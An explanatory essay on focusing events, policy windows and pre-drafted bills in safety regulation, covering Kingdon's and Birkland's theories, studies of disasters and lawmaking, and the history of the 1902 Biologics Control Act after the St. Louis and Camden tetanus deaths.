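# Focusing events, policy windows and pre-drafted bills in safety regulation

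## What do "focusing event" and "policy window" mean?

Safety laws often follow disasters, but some are drafted before the disaster happens. Two US bills to regulate medicines more strictly stalled in Congress, one from 1933 and the other from 1961. Each became law within months of news of a drug disaster. Political scientists use two terms to explain why a bill that could not pass one year passes the next. A *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. A *policy window* is a short period in which supporters can link a proposal to a recognised problem and a favourable political climate.

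A bill in Congress can stall at several points. After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces it, it goes to a committee that handles the subject. The committee's chair largely decides whether to hold hearings and call a vote, so a bill with wide support can fail because the chair declines to schedule it. Most bills get no further than committee. A bill that the committee approves, often after rewriting it, needs time on the floor of the chamber, and in the Senate a determined minority can hold it up by prolonging debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. If their versions differ, members from each may meet in a conference committee to write a compromise, which both chambers must then pass. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress dies, and its sponsor must introduce it again and start over in committee.

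### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of how proposals get past these obstacles comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on federal health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon mainly wanted to know how a subject gets onto the agenda, the set of subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Adoption is a further step, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as the formal selection of one policy idea from among its competitors.

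Kingdon started from a theory about universities. In 1972 Cohen, March and Olsen, in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described universities as "organized anarchies", where people have unclear preferences, only half understand how their own organisation works, and drift in and out of decisions. A meeting or a vacancy is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and pet solutions they have, and the outcome depends on what is in the bin that day rather than on anyone working from a problem towards a solution. Some of the contents are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon thought that much of Washington worked this way. In the passages from his book collected in University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he says people push solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or enlarging an office, rather than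 because a particular decision is coming up.

Kingdon reduced the contents of the bin to three streams, each of which runs along largely without regard to the others.

The *problem stream* consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from indicators (such as death rates or unemployment figures), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events.

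The *policy stream* holds the solutions, which circulate among specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, agency planners and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared the process to natural selection in a "primeval soup", where many ideas collide and combine but only a few survive. The survivors are mostly those that look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them.

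The *politics stream* consists of the party balance in government, the pressure from organised interests, and what politicians take to be the national mood.

An idea may need years of what Kingdon calls *softening up* to survive in the policy stream. Specialists suggest it over lunch or in a paper, a legislator introduces it as a bill, critics react, and the drafters amend the text and try again. A sponsor who introduces a bill with no hope of passing it that session may still be making it familiar, finding out who objects and fixing the parts that would keep it from passing. A pre-drafted bill, meaning legislative text written before the event that later helps it to pass, is often a product of this work.

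In Kingdon's account, *policy entrepreneurs* join the streams, an act he called *coupling*. They invest time and standing in a proposal and try to attach it to a problem when the politics allow. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of entrepreneurs who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes an analyst Kingdon interviewed, who said advocates are "like surfers waiting for the big wave" and will miss it if they aren't ready to paddle. In this comparison, advocates can use skill to take an opportunity, but they don't create it.

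### When windows open and close

Kingdon describes two kinds of policy window. A *problem window* opens when a new problem captures officials' attention, and a *political window* opens when politics shifts, for example through a change of administration or a swing in the seats each party holds. He also separates windows by how predictable they are, a distinction that Howlett (1998) draws out of Kingdon's text in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*. An air crash gives no warning, but a law that Congress must renew by a set date creates a *scheduled window*, which everyone with an interest in the law can prepare for. Elections and budget cycles also follow a calendar, although an election's result may be a surprise.

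Howlett arranges these ideas into four types. *Routine political windows* follow from fixed procedures, while *discretionary political windows* depend on the choices of particular politicians. *Spillover problem windows* let in a related issue through a window that is already open, and *random problem windows* come from accidents and crises. Kingdon allowed for chance but held that many windows open on a fairly regular cycle.

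Howlett tested this on the Canadian parliament by counting how often members mentioned six issues in debates and committees between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, capital punishment and drug abuse. Spectral analysis, a technique that breaks a series of numbers into regular cycles, should give a nearly flat result if attention comes at random. All six issues showed fairly strong cycles. Mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell in yearly and half-yearly cycles. This is evidence against pure randomness, but it has two limits. A parliament that meets on a regular calendar will produce some cycles whatever its members discuss, and counts of mentions don't show when laws were passed.

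Most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write, because attention shifts to another problem before officials have had time to consider options from scratch. Kingdon noted that a window may also close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter once they have passed something. Opponents can also help to close it. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how supporters of a proposal hurry to attach it to a disaster, while opponents try to delay action until alarm gives way to discussion of costs. The argument for having a proposal ready rests largely on this shortage of time. If drafting a workable law takes two years and attention lasts six months, a drafter who starts on the day of the disaster will finish too late.

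### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely in his book to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a costly new imaging machine that came to stand for the rising price of American medicine, though not on any particular day or in any particular place.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, kept only the first of these senses. His 1997 definition has five parts, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes it in full.

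A focusing event must be *sudden*. Nobody can plan it as they would a protest rally, so no side gains an advantage from knowing the date. It must be *relatively rare*, which excludes ordinary road accidents, however many people they kill in total. People must be able to reasonably define it as *harmful, or as revealing the possibility of future harm*. The harm must fall, or be capable of falling, on *a definable area or community of interest*, such as a town or the patients who take a particular medicine. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event *virtually simultaneously*, so that officials and companies have no head start in containing the story.

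Birkland dropped the other two senses partly for practical reasons. Advocates make and spread symbols all the time, so a symbol has no clear before and after. Personal experience may explain why a senator cares about a disease, but it is a motive, not an event. A disaster has a date and a place, so a researcher can record the deaths, the damage and the number of people who might reasonably be affected, then measure whether the volume of discussion in Congress changed. Researchers can form a hypothesis using the narrower term, whereas the broad one mostly limits them to describing events after the fact.

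The definition also includes the word *potential*, because an explosion may satisfy all five parts and still change nothing. Birkland calls an event a *potential focusing event* until its effects are visible, and he has generally looked for them in the following two years. He calls the theory "retrodictive", meaning that it can explain why an event became focal but cannot forecast that one will.

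In the 2019 paper, Birkland argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its goals. This revises his earlier work, which implied that an event with a clear time and place leaves less room for argument about what went wrong and how to fix it. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 reopened debates about nuclear power in several countries, which drew different conclusions from it. In Birkland's revised view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a policy by itself.

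### Three invented cases

Suppose that a fertiliser warehouse explodes and kills forty people in a small town. The explosion clearly meets Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it is sudden, rare and harmful, it strikes a definable place, and the governor and the public both see pictures of it within the hour. It is also a disaster in Kingdon's sense. Whether it becomes an actual focusing event depends on what legislators do next.

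Suppose a common heart medicine slightly raises the risk of stroke. Over six years it causes several thousand extra deaths, and for most of that time only a few statisticians suspect the cause. The toll is far larger than the explosion's, and the patients are a community of interest, but the harm is not sudden and experts know of it well before the public. In Kingdon's terms it is an indicator. DeLeo and his co-authors concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event either, although many commentators had called it one. Experts had expected a pandemic, the disease spread over months, and it was not confined to any one place. They still found that it had a profound effect on the attention of Congress and the national news media. An emergency can therefore dominate the agenda without being a focusing event.

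The line between the two kinds is blurred. DeLeo and colleagues point to the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when cases rose so fast that the effect resembled a sudden shock. Similarly, if the maker of the invented heart medicine withdrew it and every news bulletin carried the estimate of deaths, the disclosure would be sudden and public even though the harm had built up slowly. An analyst would then have to decide whether the event was the deaths or the announcement.

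In the last case, a valve fails at a chemical plant, and a worker closes it by hand minutes before toxic gas would have reached a school, so nobody is hurt. Birkland's definition covers this case because the event reveals a possible future harm to an identifiable community. But the definition also requires that people find out. The failure would not be a potential focusing event if the company recorded it in an internal log that a regulator read a year later, but it might be if a parent filmed the evacuation. The usual measures of an event's size also work poorly for near misses, because deaths and damage are both zero. Kingdon uses the term more broadly and includes personal experience, so this near miss would count for a legislator whose own child was at the school.

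### Is the framework too loose to test?

Scholars now call Kingdon's theory the Multiple Streams Framework, and it is one of the most popular in the study of public policy. Critics think it is popular partly because analysts can fit its metaphors of streams, windows and soup to almost any story. An analyst can explain a law's passage by saying that the streams joined, and its failure by saying that a stream was not ready, the entrepreneur lacked skill, or the window closed. No outcome can count against the theory unless somebody has said beforehand how to recognize a ready stream.

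In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis defend the framework but accept much of this. They cite several critiques from 2016, including one by Paul Cairney and Michael Jones, which charged that applications of the framework lacked rigour and did not define or measure its main concepts consistently. A review of more than 300 articles from 2000 to 2013, published the same year by Jones and others, found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on their definitions. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard summaries of the framework, but researchers stated in only 334 of the abstracts, about one in ten, that they were applying the framework.

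The relation between coupling and policy windows also varies from text to text. In *During Disaster*, joining the streams creates the window, whereas in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, which shares an author with it, the streams can be joined only once the window opens. An entrepreneur with a pre-drafted bill can therefore help to open a window on the first account, but has to wait for one on the second.

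Defenders of the framework have responded by turning its metaphors into hypotheses that could be proved wrong. An international network of researchers now tests a shared list of these hypotheses in parliamentary, presidential and authoritarian systems. The network has also extended the framework from agenda setting to later stages such as decision-making and implementation, which is necessary for explaining why a bill *passed*. By 2025, researchers had applied the framework to every stage of policymaking except evaluation, according to an International Public Policy Association panel on its first forty years. The framework's spread is not evidence that it is true, and a single case study will rarely refute it, because researchers can redescribe one case in too many ways.

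The objection has more force against some parts of the theory than others. "The streams came together" is close to unfalsifiable, but researchers can test Howlett's claim that routine windows open more often than random ones. They can also test the claim that, once a window opens, proposals specialists have already worked over do better than proposals drafted on the spot. To do so, a researcher would have to establish what state a bill was in before the disaster, and also count the finished bills that failed even though a window was open.

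## When does a disaster lead to new law, and when does it not?

Many disasters bring a burst of news coverage and a few hearings in Congress, but nothing more. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out why some go further. He recorded the severity of each event, using measures such as deaths and damage, and looked for a response in the news and in congressional testimony. Both show that people noticed an event, but testimony also shows who came to Washington afterwards and whether they wanted relief money, more research or a new law.

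The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, while the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland points to two differences. Oil on the beaches was visible, whereas the harm from the reactor was intangible, and both sides of the nuclear power debate had taken firm positions before the accident.

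In a 1998 article, Birkland argued that an event's effect on the agenda depends partly on how well the specialists in that field are organised. Earthquakes had a community of seismologists and engineers with a programme of research and safer building to promote, and each earthquake gave them an occasion to press for it. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief and repairs. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a problem gets further if somebody has a worked-out proposal to attach to it. Four fields are too few to separate the causes, though. Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in visibility, polarisation and the groups involved, and any of these could explain the gap between them.

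### What groups do after an event

The 1998 article also describes what interest groups do after an event. Groups that want change mobilise by recruiting members, briefing journalists and asking to testify. They try to *expand* the issue by presenting the event as one case of a wider failure, while groups content with the existing rules try to *contain* it. If a fertiliser warehouse explodes, for example, campaigners will point out that hundreds of other towns have one like it. The owner will blame a careless manager and note that the rules already forbid what the manager did.

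A disaster's suddenness draws attention to the harm, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that it also supports the claim that nobody could have foreseen it, which shifts the blame from people to chance. They add that in a bitterly divided field, each side may fill the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. Their example is school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom change policy.

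*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) partly contradicts them. It covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014, along with 169 mass shootings, each with at least four victims killed. It compares changes in legislation in states that had a shooting with changes over the same years in states that had none. A shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, but by an imprecise estimate, each death in one had as much effect on the number of bills as roughly 125 ordinary gun homicides.

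For enacted laws, Luca and colleagues found that the effect of a shooting depended on which party held power. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. They found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, except for a rise after shootings with ten or more deaths, which rests on only eleven observations. Organisation may also partly explain this, since gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. The results on loosening and tightening need some caution because they cover only the 37% of laws that two readers independently agreed did one or the other. Even so, supporters of stricter rules can't assume that a shocking event will help them rather than their opponents.

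### Does a worse disaster bring more law?

An event's severity is a poor guide even to how much attention it will get. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and others that began with the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Police in the United States kill many unarmed Black men every year, but almost none of the other deaths received comparable coverage. *Upsetting the agenda* (2015) covers more than two decades of the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Its members chose which foreign crises to take up partly on humanitarian grounds and partly according to their geopolitical interests, and man-made incidents were more likely than most to be taken up.

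Attention may also depend on what else people have recently lived through. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to compare public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that interest fell significantly during the pandemic and that the fall continued afterwards. With only six storms in each period, one or two exceptional ones could skew the comparison.

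The largest test of whether disasters change policy found no effect. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries whose governments graded their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction measures, from 1 to 5, between 2007 and 2015. The researchers used records of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards since 1970 to identify countries that had recently suffered more than was usual for them. Those countries did not improve their policies more than the others, and the correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but Chile, which had also suffered unusually large losses, reported a rise of 0.85 points, the second largest in the study.

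Governments graded themselves in this study, and a national average may hide one important law. Every country in the final sample had experienced some hazard, so Nohrstedt and colleagues could compare countries that had more disasters with those that had fewer, but not with countries that had none.

A very severe disaster may hinder legislation. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, argue that such a disaster increases voters' support for climate policy but leaves the government with less money because of the rebuilding. In their model, the shortage of money outweighs the added support if the damage is bad enough. They illustrate this with the windstorms that struck western Europe in 1990. In Luxembourg, where extreme weather that year cost about 3% of GDP, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30% between 1989 and 1991. Yet Luxembourg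 was the only country in the comparison that did not pass climate laws faster over the next two decades than in the 1980s.

Galanis and colleagues present the windstorms as an illustration, not a definitive test, and a small country may pass few climate laws for many other reasons. Their mechanism probably matters less for product safety, because a poisoning leaves no towns to rebuild and a rule about medicines costs the treasury little.

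An average close to zero can also hide effects that differ from place to place. Gazmararian and Milner (2025), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming*, find that disasters lead to laws cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but only in countries highly vulnerable to future climate damage, where politicians have more reason to act. Similarly, in the gun study, the number of gun laws enacted after a shooting rose by a statistically uncertain 9% across all states, but by a clear 32% in Republican legislatures.

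### Why slow crises behave differently

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, partly because of its timing. American officials had about three weeks' notice before the first confirmed case in the United States on 20 January 2020. DeLeo and colleagues also argue that officials and the public did not learn of the disease at the same time. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January, and heavy coverage began only in February and March. This second argument is weak, since the first *Times* report came only six days after the Chinese announcement and Birkland's definition requires only "virtually" simultaneous knowledge.

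To measure the pandemic's effect on the agenda, DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of Congress's proceedings, for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They report that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases (one standard deviation) went with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more news stories. These percentages are too low, because the model's coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, are on a logarithmic scale and correspond to about a doubling of entries and a thirtyfold rise in stories. However, only nine months of the data come from the pandemic.

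Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020. The first, which provided $8.3 billion in emergency spending, became law two days after its introduction. Nearly all of the laws paid for relief, testing or care, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. Legislators were dealing with ongoing harm. They also worked remotely for much of the time, which made it harder to exchange ideas and build support for anything beyond the emergency.

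DeLeo and colleagues suggest that it matters how fast the signs of harm in a crisis build up and how long the effects last. SARS, a respiratory disease related to COVID-19, spread rapidly in 2003 and was mostly under control within months. It drew attention as a sudden disaster does, then faded before anyone was likely to learn much from it. Cases of avian influenza built up slowly over several years in the same decade. That gave American policymakers time to reconsider how they organised for health emergencies and who was liable for harm from vaccines, although the feared pandemic never came. COVID-19 spread fast and its effects lasted, so it opened several policy windows, which Congress used mainly for relief.

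A slow crisis gives people more time to prepare, but there may be no single moment when everyone is alarmed enough to act. Repeated events can partly make up for the lack of such a moment. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that policy changes as experience of similar events accumulates.

### A new law is not proof that anyone learned

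In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguished several steps that accounts of disaster and reform often treat as one. An event may attract attention, groups may then mobilise and argue about its causes, and the legislature may change the law. The change is evidence of learning only if it draws on that argument. Legislators may instead copy another government's policy or pass something merely to be seen to act.

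DeLeo and colleagues distinguish *instrumental learning*, which improves a policy's tools, from *social learning*, which changes how people understand the problem and its causes. They found one instance of instrumental learning among the COVID-19 laws. Small businesses complained that an emergency loan programme restricted how they could spend the money, and Congress loosened the restrictions in June 2020. Many laws passed after disasters show neither kind of learning because they only send more money to existing programmes.

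Birkland thinks policymakers made very large changes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but drew the wrong lesson from them. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), he argues that the attacks revealed weaknesses in intelligence, military planning and immigration control, but few in emergency management. Rescuers in New York and at the Pentagon had coped fairly well, despite communications failures. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states deal with floods and hurricanes, into the new Department of Homeland Security. It left the FBI and the CIA out of the department, although they had far more to do with preventing attacks.

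Birkland argues that the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to handle natural disasters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave FEMA back the preparedness work it had lost in the reorganisation. His case has gaps, which he partly acknowledges. FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency. Judging whether legislators drew the correct lesson also requires deciding what the lesson was, and analysts are likely to disagree about that more than about whether a law passed.

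### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Histories of safety regulation often start with a law and work back to the disaster that came before it, so they miss the disasters that didn't lead to a law. The invented figures below show how many of 200 two-year periods, across various fields of safety regulation, had a disaster, a new law, both or neither.

| | New law | No new law | Share with a new law |
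|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| No disaster | 8 | 152 | 5% |

A historian who starts from the 18 laws will find that 10 of them, or 56%, followed a disaster, but only 25% of disasters led to a law. Studying only those 10 cases also can't show whether disasters make laws more likely, because their histories would be the same however many other disasters led to no law. In the table, laws were more likely after a disaster than in periods without one, which produced a law only 5% of the time. If 390 disasters had led to no law, instead of 30, the rate after a disaster would be 10 in 400, or 2.5%, which is lower than the rate without one.

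The same difficulty applies to pre-drafted bills. Suppose that 7 of the 10 laws that followed disasters began as bills drafted beforehand. If such a bill was ready before 20 of the 40 disasters in the table, a law followed 35% of the disasters with a bill ready and 15% of those without. If one was ready before 36, the figures are 19% and 75%. The American drug laws of 1902, 1938, 1962 and 2007 are all successes, so we can learn from them how a waiting bill contributed to a law, but not how often waiting bills succeed. Even a complete count would leave some doubt about whether the bills helped cause the laws, because legislators tend to draft bills in fields where pressure for a law is already building.

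To do better, a researcher would need a list of potential focusing events chosen by their features rather than their consequences. For each event, the researcher would record which bills already existed, how far they had progressed, who controlled the legislature, whether a law followed within a fixed time, and what that law changed. The list would also need comparable places or periods in which no such event occurred.

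Researchers have collected some of this data. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that earlier work on natural hazards relied mainly on single cases or small groups of cases. The data and code from their own much larger study are available in Uppsala University's data repository. Luca and colleagues come closest to the full design because their data include shootings, bills, laws and states without a shooting. Neither study covers medicines or whether a suitable bill was ready before the event.

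A bill's date of introduction does not reliably show when its text was written. Two of the eleven COVID-19 laws, including the $2 trillion CARES Act, appear in the congressional record as bills from January 2019, almost a year before anyone had identified the virus, because Congress replaced the text of unrelated bills. A researcher would have to compare the wording of each law with earlier drafts. The state records that Luca and colleagues used would be a good place to start because they include a summary of each gun bill and a timeline of its progress. A study of federal drug laws would be harder because there is no second Congress, unaffected by a disaster, to use as a comparison.

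## What law followed the contaminated vaccine deaths of 1901?

In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them with a contaminated diphtheria medicine. In Camden, New Jersey, eleven people died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. On 1 July 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act, which barred companies from selling vaccines and similar products across state lines without a federal licence. Unlike the drug bills of 1933 and 1961, this one was not already before Congress when the deaths occurred. Officials had talked about regulation, but historians have found no earlier bill.

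### A horse named Jim

Diphtheria is a throat infection that killed many young children. The bacteria cause harm by releasing a toxin. In the early 1890s European scientists found that an animal injected with the toxin produces an *antitoxin* that neutralises it, and that doctors can pass this on to a patient in the animal's blood serum. To make antitoxin, a laboratory grew the bacteria, filtered them out and injected the remaining toxin into horses in rising doses over weeks or months. Staff then drew several litres of blood, let it clot and bottled the serum, along with any other toxins in the horse's blood.

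St. Louis made its own antitoxin and gave it to doctors for free. *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2016) describes a low-budget operation in which a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor used horses stabled at the city poorhouse. Staff bled Jim, a retired milk-wagon horse, on 30 September 1901. Handlers saw signs of tetanus the next day and killed him on 2 October, according to *Hero Horses in the Fight Against Disease* (Richter and Emrich, 2021). The blood drawn on 30 September already contained tetanus toxin, but some of the serum went to doctors under the date of an earlier bleeding, when Jim was healthy. Earlier stocks had run out, and nobody had tested the new serum on guinea pigs.

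On 26 October a doctor reported two cases of tetanus to the health department, which recalled the remaining bottles. By 7 November thirteen children were dead. US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO* reproduces a medical historian's summary of the city's inquiry, which ended in February 1902. The inquiry found that the bacteriologist, Amand Ravold, knew the serum was dangerous but neglected to make sure it was destroyed. The janitor, Henry Taylor, had bottled it without fully understanding the danger, and both men lost their jobs.

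Newspapers across the country followed the story for weeks. Coleman reports that parents in Chicago refused antitoxin and that diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in November. A Philadelphia newspaper reported at the time that the death rate among diphtheria patients in St. Louis had dropped from 35% to about 6% when the city began making antitoxin, so a loss of trust could easily kill more children than the contaminated serum had. The serum deaths closely fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and officials learned of them only days before the public did.

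### The disputed deaths in Camden

Smallpox vaccine carried different risks. Makers infected calves with a milder related virus and collected material from the sores, which doctors then scratched into a patient's arm. Bacteria from the animal could contaminate the vaccine, and dirt could get into the scratch afterwards. In 1901 a smallpox epidemic increased demand, and some makers rushed out vaccine that was contaminated or did not work.

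Coleman counts about eighty cases of tetanus among recently vaccinated people in Camden, including the eleven deaths, although other accounts give nine deaths. The city's Board of Health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that tetanus had entered the wounds when the scabs came off. *Progress in Fevers* (1902), a digest of medical research, summarises a study by a Dr Willson of 52 cases of tetanus after vaccination since 1839, which supported the Board's conclusion. Repeated tests had found no tetanus bacteria in the suspected vaccines, and the wound had been grossly neglected in every case for which there was information about it.

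Many doctors were not convinced. There had never been so many cases in one year, and almost all the Camden vaccine came from one company, H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia. Its rivals worried that suspicion would spread to them. Parke, Davis & Co., a Detroit manufacturer, denied in a letter to a medical journal that anyone who died had received its vaccine, and added, "We incriminate no one's vaccine" (*Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus*, 1902).

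Nobody settled what had caused the Camden deaths, but there was little doubt that vaccines were contaminated. In February 1902 Milton Rosenau, director of the federal Hygienic Laboratory, told the New York Academy of Medicine that products from various manufacturers contained large numbers of bacteria, and called for government control. His laboratory was a small bacteriology lab within the Marine Hospital Service, which cared for merchant sailors and later became the Public Health Service.

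### A bill with borrowed wording

The service had already published material for a law in its journal on 17 January 1902, in an article titled *Governmental control of therapeutic serums, vaccine, etc* by Geddings, the laboratory's acting director. Geddings cited the "unfortunate results" in two cities and suggested that the government inspect commercial producers, but he thought it impracticable and possibly undesirable for the government to make the products itself. Most of the article was translated European laws.

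Congress used some of the same language. A French law of 1895 covered viruses, "therapeutic serums, modified toxins, and analogous products", and an Italian law of 1899 added antitoxins and vaccines. The American Act covers any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product". Whoever drafted it had probably read the article. But the Act has no testing requirement like those in Italy and Germany. Italy required a government-appointed scientist to test the products, and Germany allowed the sale of diphtheria serum only after a state institute had tested and approved it.

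The service may have started work before January. In its annual report for 1902, quoted by Coleman, it wrote that it had been considering a bill "for some time" and had gathered information for one, but it did not say whether this began before the deaths. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, follows the historian Ramunas Kondratas in saying that there had been only talk before 1901. The Act therefore did not begin as a pre-drafted bill, but its drafters had foreign laws to copy.

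### Eighty-eight days in Congress

Senator John Spooner of Wisconsin introduced the bill on 4 April 1902, and an identical one appeared in the House the next day. Both went to the committees for the District of Columbia. The Medical Society of the District of Columbia endorsed the bill that month but objected to letting the Treasury secretary write the rules alone. It proposed a board of officials instead, and Congress eventually gave the job to the surgeons general of the Army, the Navy and the Marine Hospital Service, subject to the secretary's approval. The District's commissioners also asked Congress to drop a ban on using products after their expiry date. Both chambers passed the bill in the last days of the session in June.

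Coleman found that the bill had no hearings, floor debates or recorded votes. *The New York Times* called it "a dangerous expansion of Federal authority" but supported it because it considered the danger to health worse. The deaths had received weeks of national coverage, but Junod writes that the signing attracted no publicity or comment. In October a conference of state and provincial health boards recommended that qualified government officials supervise private vaccine makers, apparently unaware that Congress had provided for this in July.

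### What the Act required

The law, U.S. Congress' *To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins, and analogous products* (1902), is less than two pages long. It bans the sale of these products in the District of Columbia, between states or in foreign trade unless they come from an establishment licensed by the Treasury secretary. Each package must carry the product's proper name, the maker's name, address and licence number, and an expiry date. Treasury staff may inspect an establishment at any reasonable hour, and foreign makers must accept inspection as a condition of their licence. The penalty for breaking the law is a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both.

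The Act did not cover products made and used within a single state. It would have covered vaccine shipped from Philadelphia to Camden, but not the serum that St. Louis made for its own doctors.

The ban on unlicensed sales was to start six months after the board issued its rules, and the first rules took effect on 21 August 1903. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) says that the rules required makers to renew their licences every year and undergo inspections. They also required the service to buy licensed products on the open market and test them for purity and potency. A maker whose product failed had fifteen days to correct the problem before facing suspension, and could lose its licence after sixty days. The rules set no standards for how to make a product. The first such standards came in 1906, when the service ordered makers to test every batch of smallpox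 vaccine for microbes, with a special check for tetanus.

The Act also did not require products to be effective. Two weeks before the rules took effect, a company applied for a licence to sell an oral "serum" of urea and mercury as a cure for "blood poison". Officials considered it quackery but found nothing in the Act that let them refuse a product for being useless. They rejected the application on the ground that the company bought its ingredients and so did not "propagate" anything, as the Act required licensed establishments to do.

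### Who wanted the law?

The usual explanation is that Congress acted because children had died. FDA's centenary history goes straight from the deaths to the law. Junod credits the Medical Society with proposing it, and Parascandola, in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*, agrees but adds that the Hygienic Laboratory cooperated. These accounts explain why the bill appeared in 1902, but not why a Congress that usually opposed regulating business passed it without argument.

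Coleman argues that the large manufacturers wanted the law and that the Marine Hospital Service secretly helped them get it. The historian Jonathan Liebenau had earlier reached the same view about the manufacturers without citing a source. The manufacturers mainly feared that governments would take over their business. New York and other cities already made biologics, and more than four thousand doctors and druggists had signed a petition asking New York to stop. After the deaths, Massachusetts moved towards making its own smallpox vaccine. A federal licence would reassure customers and weaken the argument for public production.

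The manufacturers had useful connections in the Senate. Spooner was one of four Republican senators who controlled its business. James McMillan of Michigan, an ally of the four, chaired the Senate's District committee. He had earlier backed Parke-Davis when it complained that the Agriculture Department was giving away animal vaccines. In August 1902 Parke-Davis wrote to the service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

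Coleman calls the evidence overwhelming, but it is circumstantial, since the archives no longer hold the service's papers on the bill. Some of it has an innocent explanation. Coleman thinks the bill should have gone to the Commerce Committee, but its title began with sales in the District of Columbia, which gave the District committee some claim to it. Coleman also finds it suspicious that the Medical Society's statement mentioned St. Louis, where the city had made the serum, but not Camden, where the suspect was a private company. The Society may simply have preferred the case whose cause was known. Still, the bill would not have prevented the St. Louis disaster, so Camden would have been the better example. The speed of the bill's passage is harder to explain without the manufacturers' support.

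The large makers may also have wanted to drive out weaker competitors, and Parke-Davis's letter is consistent with either that motive or a concern for safety. In the first round of inspections, officials visited ten plants and recommended refusing licences to four, two of which corrected their faults and asked for another inspection. Several other businesses closed rather than face inspectors. But strict rules would have driven out some competitors even if every supporter cared only about safety, because some small producers were dirty.

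The service also gained from the law. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh suggest that its new regulatory duties protected laboratory research that was politically more vulnerable, and Parascandola says that the Act enlarged the laboratory. A separate law, signed on the same day, reorganised the service and renamed it the Public Health and Marine Hospital Service. These benefits do not show that ambition was behind the bill, and the service had to share its rule-making power with two military surgeons general. But it did have influence, which is easier to see in the text of the law than in the politics of passing it. The service supplied the foreign models and the test results, and by its own account it freely advised the Medical Society.

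### The bill that had to wait until 1906

Congress was considering a broader food and drug bill at the same time. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Agriculture Department, had campaigned publicly for a national law against adulteration since the mid-1890s, according to West Virginia University's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024). In 1902 Congress let the department set food standards but did not pass the broader bill.

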